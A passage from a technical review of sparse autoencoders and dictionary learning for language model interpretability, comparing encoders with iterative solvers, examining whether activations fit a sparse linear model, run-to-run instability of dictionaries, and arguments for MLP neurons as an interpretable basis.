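Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the work among groups of encoders, as a compromise between a solver and a single shared encoder. This eliminated dead latents on Gemma, but the latents predicted concepts less well than those of a standard autoencoder.

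### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it should have particular difficulty with unfamiliar combinations, whereas a solver uses only the dictionary and the current input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this difference with synthetic data.

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. The training data combine feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but only the test data combine features 1 and 3. In the larger versions, feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. The task is to predict from the code whether feature 1's strength exceeds 0.5. A classifier may learn to rely on the features that usually accompany feature 1, and then fail when they are absent.

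In the small example, the autoencoder encoded the new combination as if it were one of the old ones. Adding a layer of 256 units to the encoder made its codes almost perfect on familiar combinations but did not help with the new one. A deeper encoder can therefore reduce the average gap, as O'Neill and colleagues found, and still fail on new data.

The larger experiments had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with ten active at once. FISTA with the true dictionary predicted feature 1 correctly about 97% of the time on new combinations, whatever the number of features. Its codes correlated closely with the true ones, although the paper gives the lowest score as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. The compressed data therefore still contained the information.

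To separate the encoder from the dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues next held the dictionaries of trained autoencoders fixed and computed new codes with FISTA. They compared these codes with the encoder's and with classical dictionary learning, which used FISTA throughout.

| Dictionary | Method for finding codes | Typical correlation with the true codes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by an autoencoder | The autoencoder's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
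| Learned by an autoencoder | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 with fewer features, about 0.3 with 10,000 |

Starting FISTA from the encoder's code made no difference after 100 iterations, since the L1 problem is convex. Changing the penalty helped only a little. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders.

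Most autoencoders also learned inaccurate atoms. With 100 features, classical learning found atoms with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 to the true ones, while most autoencoders stopped improving at lower values. TopK was the exception, with a similarity of 0.93. Its codes had a correlation of about 0.87 with the true codes, although in another experiment with 100 features that correlation was only 0.35 to 0.45. When classical learning started from TopK's dictionary, it needed about 5 rounds of updates instead of 50 to reach a similarity of 0.94.

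With 5,000 features, no method found the right dictionary. Autoencoders and classical dictionary learning both produced atoms whose average similarity to the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35. The standard autoencoder activated about 120 latents per input instead of ten, and fewer than 1% of those matched features that were present. The TopK autoencoder activated ten latents, as it should, but only 3% of them were correct.

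Classical learning may have failed with 5,000 features mostly because it had too little data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training vectors, so with 5,000 features, each feature was active in only about ten vectors. Classical learning also did poorly with 100 features when each appeared about ten times, reaching a correlation of around 0.5, but the correlation rose to 0.98 with ten times as much data. The experiments therefore do not show that classical learning would fail with 5,000 features and plenty of data.

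With 100 features, ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even as the training set grew to 100,000 vectors, and JumpReLU autoencoders got worse.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied classical dictionary learning to language model activations. For each of eight text classification tasks, they compared classifiers trained on the resulting codes, on an autoencoder's codes, and on the original activations.

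| Model and dictionary size | Classical learning with FISTA | Autoencoder | Original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 atoms | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 atoms | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight tasks and the original activations on six. The differences are small, and the Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than autoencoders normally use. The test also included no combinations chosen to be new, because no public benchmark identifies them in natural text. The results show that FISTA works with dictionaries of this size, but not that it generalises better on language.

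### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is to blame

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that a solver helped with the true dictionary but not with the one an autoencoder had learned. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of the loss to the encoder, but measured how well reconstructions preserve a language model's predictions. These results can all be correct, because a solver can improve reconstruction with almost any dictionary, including one whose atoms are mixtures of features.

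The encoder may be the reason the dictionary is wrong. During training, each atom moves in proportion to its latent's activity, so an encoder that activates the wrong latents also moves the wrong atoms, and replacing the encoder afterwards cannot undo that. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiment identifies which part limits a finished autoencoder, but not what caused the limitation. The evidence in their appendix is mixed, since they blame the encoder in one passage and report in another that using FISTA on the fixed dictionary consistently improved results, especially for new combinations.

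Vafaii and colleagues provide more direct evidence that errors in the codes can damage the dictionary. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It treats each feature as on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that each one is present, with active latents suppressing others that overlap with them. Without this suppression, BeFOND learned a less accurate dictionary, and the difference grew as the features overlapped more.

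BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates. With ordinary gradient descent, an atom for a rare feature learns slowly because the feature seldom contributes to the gradient, and the rescaling compensates for this. The researchers trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with other methods on two tests at a width of 524,288 latents. The first measures how well a single latent predicts a concept. The second, RAVEL, changes one attribute that the model represents and checks whether the others stay the same.

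| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best autoencoder with the same training budget | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, JumpReLU | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Another iterative method, with Adam updates for the dictionary | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The method in the last row also found codes iteratively but did worse than the autoencoders, so iteration alone is not enough. The rule for updating the dictionary seems to matter at least as much, which supports Barin-Pacela and colleagues' emphasis on dictionary learning. The comparison also shows that a method without an encoder can work with half a million latents. BeFOND's advantage was smaller when the classifier could use five latents, and its repeated updates require more computation than an encoder.

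### Whether a solver could be too strong

In all these experiments, a more accurate code counts as an improvement. Bricken and colleagues had a reason to doubt this when they chose an autoencoder. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so a language model cannot be solving it in general. An iterative solver might therefore extract features that the activations contain but the model cannot use. An autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so they expected it to recover roughly the same features the model can.

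NP-hardness proves little here because it concerns the worst cases, which ISTA and OMP cannot solve efficiently either. These methods work when codes are sparse enough and atoms do not overlap too much, and learned ISTA shows that a network with a few layers can closely approximate an iterative solver on data similar to its training data. O'Neill and colleagues add that a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP calculations, so a single layer may be too weak a standard. Later layers in a deep model could also carry out several rounds of competition between features, although none of these experiments shows that they do.

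The comparison with an MLP layer is more persuasive. Each neuron in the next layer also starts from one weighted sum, so O'Neill and colleagues' theorem limits it in the same way that it limits a latent. If the aim is to find what the next layer can extract, an encoder that doesn't recover every code exactly is not necessarily defective.

But an encoder and an MLP of similar power can still make different errors. Training adjusts the encoder to reconstruct activations and the MLP to help predict text, so the encoder may miss a feature that the model detects well. They also differ greatly in size. Bricken and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

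It is also unclear what it means for a model to access a feature. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, each atom in an activation changes the scores of possible next tokens, so a feature can affect the model's output even if no single neuron or latent could detect it reliably.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that their GPT-2 results refute the idea that interpretability requires a simple encoder. The deeper encoder's scores support this, but a latent can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it, so interventions are better evidence. On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.800 for changing the intended attribute and 0.854 for preserving the others, compared with 0.719 and 0.776 for BatchTopK. If iterative methods mostly found directions that the model doesn't use, changing those directions should have had less effect than changing BatchTopK's.

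But RAVEL covers only selected attributes, so many of BeFOND's other latents could still be irrelevant to the model. A more direct test would be to find features that a solver detects on a token but an encoder misses, remove them from the activation, and measure whether the model's predictions change.

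## Whether activations fit the sparse linear model

Solvers and encoders can both find a sparse linear code only if the activations have one. Sparse coding assumes that each x is a linear sum of atoms, that only a few atoms are active at once, that their coefficients are roughly independent, and that one fixed dictionary fits all the data. Interpretability researchers mostly adopted these assumptions before testing them.

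### Measuring sparsity

Early work judged dictionaries by how easily people could describe the atoms, which says little about whether the assumptions hold. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a number that would estimate how many features are active. L0 proved unreliable because it counts tiny coefficients in full. They preferred the ratio

(average L1 norm of a code) / (average largest coefficient in a code).

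For a code with three coefficients of 2 and ten of 0.01, L0 is 13, but the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest is only 3.05. The main measure, the normalised loss, adds to this ratio the squared reconstruction error divided by the product of λ and the average largest coefficient, so a dictionary can't score well if its reconstructions leave out much of x.

On artificial sparse data, both measures matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also distinguished three sparse linear datasets from three datasets that were not sparse linear. Deng and colleagues then applied sparse coding to the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT models, and to every layer of four BERT models. They computed the codes by iterative optimisation, so the limits of a one-pass encoder did not affect the results. The embeddings of every model were much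 sparser than Gaussian data. All the BERT layers were sparse too, with the first and last the sparsest.

This is evidence that activations have some sparse structure, but a Gaussian is a weak baseline. Clustered data would also look sparse, with one atom per cluster, even if no features combined. The measures also become less reliable when there are far more features than dimensions, as under the superposition hypothesis, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian.

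Linearity is harder to test. Linear probes can recover many features from an activation x, but that doesn't show that x is the sum of their contributions. For example, if x = (1, 1) and three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), projecting x onto these directions gives 1, 1 and 1.41. All three values may be meaningful, but multiplying each by its direction and adding the results gives (2, 2), which is twice x.

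Reconstruction error tests the sum directly, but the usual figures are misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. These values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along the first principal component. An autoencoder reconstructs that one direction almost perfectly, and if its share of the variance is w, then

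unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of all variance / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction holds nearly all the variance in the activations. An autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. With 64 active latents, standard autoencoders left between 12% and 33% unexplained. The dictionaries had only four times as many atoms as dimensions, so larger ones would probably do better. Still, a sparse sum of this size describes activations less accurately than the figures for total variance suggest.

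### Randomly initialised transformers

Even a good sparse description of the activations might reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on activations from the trained models, from the same models before any training, and from copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained models a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent embedding.

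A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores for random and trained models were similar, and both were far from the control's. Standard measures of reconstruction quality showed broadly the same pattern.

The control suggests why. Even with random embeddings, a word has the same vector every time it appears, so the input to the first layer already has a sparse code with one active atom. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the dictionary but not the code, because if x = Df then Wx = (WD)f. Heap and colleagues found in toy examples that a random network with a ReLU can also preserve this sparse structure, and might even strengthen it.

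One difference was that in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Training therefore has an effect that the interpretability scores don't capture. The sparsity that Deng and colleagues measured in BERT's later layers could likewise come partly from the text.

### Correlation across tokens

Sparse coding's prior is a product over coefficients, and the training loss is a sum over tokens, so the implied prior is also a product over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that this prior treats the concepts in successive tokens as independent. Suppose a feature for Harry Potter is active on 1% of tokens. If activations were independent across tokens, the feature would be active on both of two neighbouring tokens with probability 0.0001. In real text, passages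 about Harry Potter span many tokens, so the true probability is closer to 0.01.

Lubana and colleagues measured two departures from independence in two pretrained language models. First, they projected each activation onto the principal components of up to 100 activations just before it, which accounted for up to about 80% of its variance. Second, the number of dimensions the activations occupied grew steadily with position in the text, whereas it stayed almost constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. A fixed number of active latents per token may therefore be too small late in a document. They prove that when this number is too small, nearby activations can get different sets of active latents, which hides how close the activations are.

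One alternative splits each activation into a part that attention can predict from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to have a sparse code. The predictable part tracked events in stories and captured the correct parse of sentences that mislead readers at first. Ordinary autoencoders handled both poorly.

Dependence between tokens is the clearest mismatch with the classical assumptions, but it affects the equation x ≈ Df the least. Each activation can be a sparse sum even if its code resembles the previous one, and Gribonval and colleagues' recovery theorem does not require independent coefficients. An incorrect prior matters mainly when several codes fit about equally well, since the prior then determines which one is chosen. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can activate more latents on later tokens, although their training does not assume that later tokens need more.

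### Different runs, different atoms

If training runs have all found the true dictionary, they must agree, but runs that differ only in their random initialization often don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of latents on Llama-3-8B had a match in a second run. Researchers usually count two atoms as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees.

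Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose three causes:

- Latents cannot be negative, so a dictionary may spend two atoms, d and −d, on one feature that varies in both directions.
- Atoms that are active together may overlap too much for their coefficients to be unique.
- A one-layer encoder may be too weak to find the right code.

They addressed each cause in turn by allowing negative coefficients, penalising overlap between atoms likely to be active together, and replacing the encoder with five steps modelled on learned ISTA. The table shows the agreement between runs on artificial data, which they built as sparse sums of 4,096 random directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. Agreement between dictionaries is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms. Agreement between codes is the number of latents active in both runs divided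 by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data: dictionaries | Artificial data: codes | Pythia: dictionaries | Pythia: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With 40 active latents per token, a score of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 match, and 0.63 means about 31. Plain TopK was at a disadvantage on the artificial data because half of the true coefficients were negative.

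On data that fit the sparse linear model exactly, the three changes together made the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the worst agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues blame this disagreement on the optimisation, which may settle on different solutions in different runs. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of one dictionary, so many dictionaries fit them about equally well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

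The sparsity penalty also affects how closely dictionaries from different runs agree. Choi and colleagues compared runs on GPT-2 small with about 32 active latents per token and four times as many atoms as dimensions. Their agreement score was 0.91 for ReLU autoencoders, 0.83 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.71 for Matryoshka autoencoders.

Delisle and Tan explain part of this difference. In five models with massive activations, they ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. Only 5% to 11% of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. This gap arises because many different sets of atoms can represent the dominant direction. Suppose the component of x along that direction is (10, 0). One atom, (1, 0), can represent it with a coefficient of 10. So can the pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with coefficients of 8.33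 each, and so can countless other pairs. TopK doesn't favor any of these solutions as long as they fit within its limit of 64 latents. An L1 penalty favors the single atom, because its coefficient is 10, while the pair's coefficients sum to 16.7.

Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95% and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction error. So the penalty that researchers dropped because it shrinks activations had also been making their dictionaries more consistent. Removing the dominant direction before training also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations do not explain why the other latents disagree.

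### Atoms that recur

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account of the disagreement. They assume that a true dictionary exists and ask what a much smaller one, trained on a particular dataset, would learn. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a small dictionary with low enough error recovers the most common true atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. A small dictionary could instead use one atom for a common combination, such as a tree beside a pavement, but it would then need two atoms to describe a tree on its own.

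This theory predicts that many atoms in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and that dictionaries trained on different datasets should share the atoms common in both. The test used two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across datasets. For principal components, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

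They also found that feature splitting sometimes reversed. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit had caused the splitting.

These results conflict less with the instability than they first appear to. More common features were more likely to persist, so runs may differ mainly in their rare features. An atom from a 4,096-atom dictionary also has many more possible matches in a dictionary 32 times the size than in another of the same size. Delisle and Tan report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual latents often fail to recur but the subspaces they span largely do, and that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

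Recurring atoms do not prove that a true dictionary exists, because a topic that appears in two datasets could produce similar atoms in both even if the model did not build its vectors from a fixed set of features. The tests also used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, so the results may not hold for the activations of individual tokens.

### The case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether MLP activations need a learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had started from the view that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. If that view is wrong, neurons have strong advantages over a sparse autoencoder, since they reconstruct the activation exactly, are the same for every researcher, and require no training.

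Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the early evidence came from flawed architectures and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with modern architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the network used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons that look polysemantic began with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

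*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

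Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They read these contributions with the J-lens, which Anthropic computes by averaging how small changes at one layer affect later ones. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

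The "John" neuron is polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, but has one meaning if judged by its output. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several such criteria and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. Cammarata says his 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations one counts. It depends too on counting the two poles separately, because a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative then counts as two monosemantic poles, even though two features in opposite directions on one dimension were the simplest example of superposition.

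The strongest reply so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues left one MLP untouched, the expert that processes every token. Including its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Choosing which neurons to keep from all of them together would reduce this to 12% within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across 23 open models, larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 38% to 21.5%, while the number per token across all layers rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), stresses that interpretability should help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test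 prompts matters.

Even if the case for neurons is right, it applies only to the MLP layers. Most of the dictionaries described earlier decompose the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream because many more features have to share the space, but doubts that MLP neurons are compressed too, because interference in both places would create too much noise. But *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic, and adds that even perfect features would have to interact through the low-dimensional residual stream.

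Neurons offer a ready-made dictionary for part of the residual stream, since each one adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The vectors are the atoms, and the activations are the code. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million such vectors in a few thousand dimensions, so this dictionary is heavily overcomplete. But it omits what attention adds, and the code is not very sparse. The model needs 286,000 neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, whereas the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 atoms to describe an activation, though less exactly.
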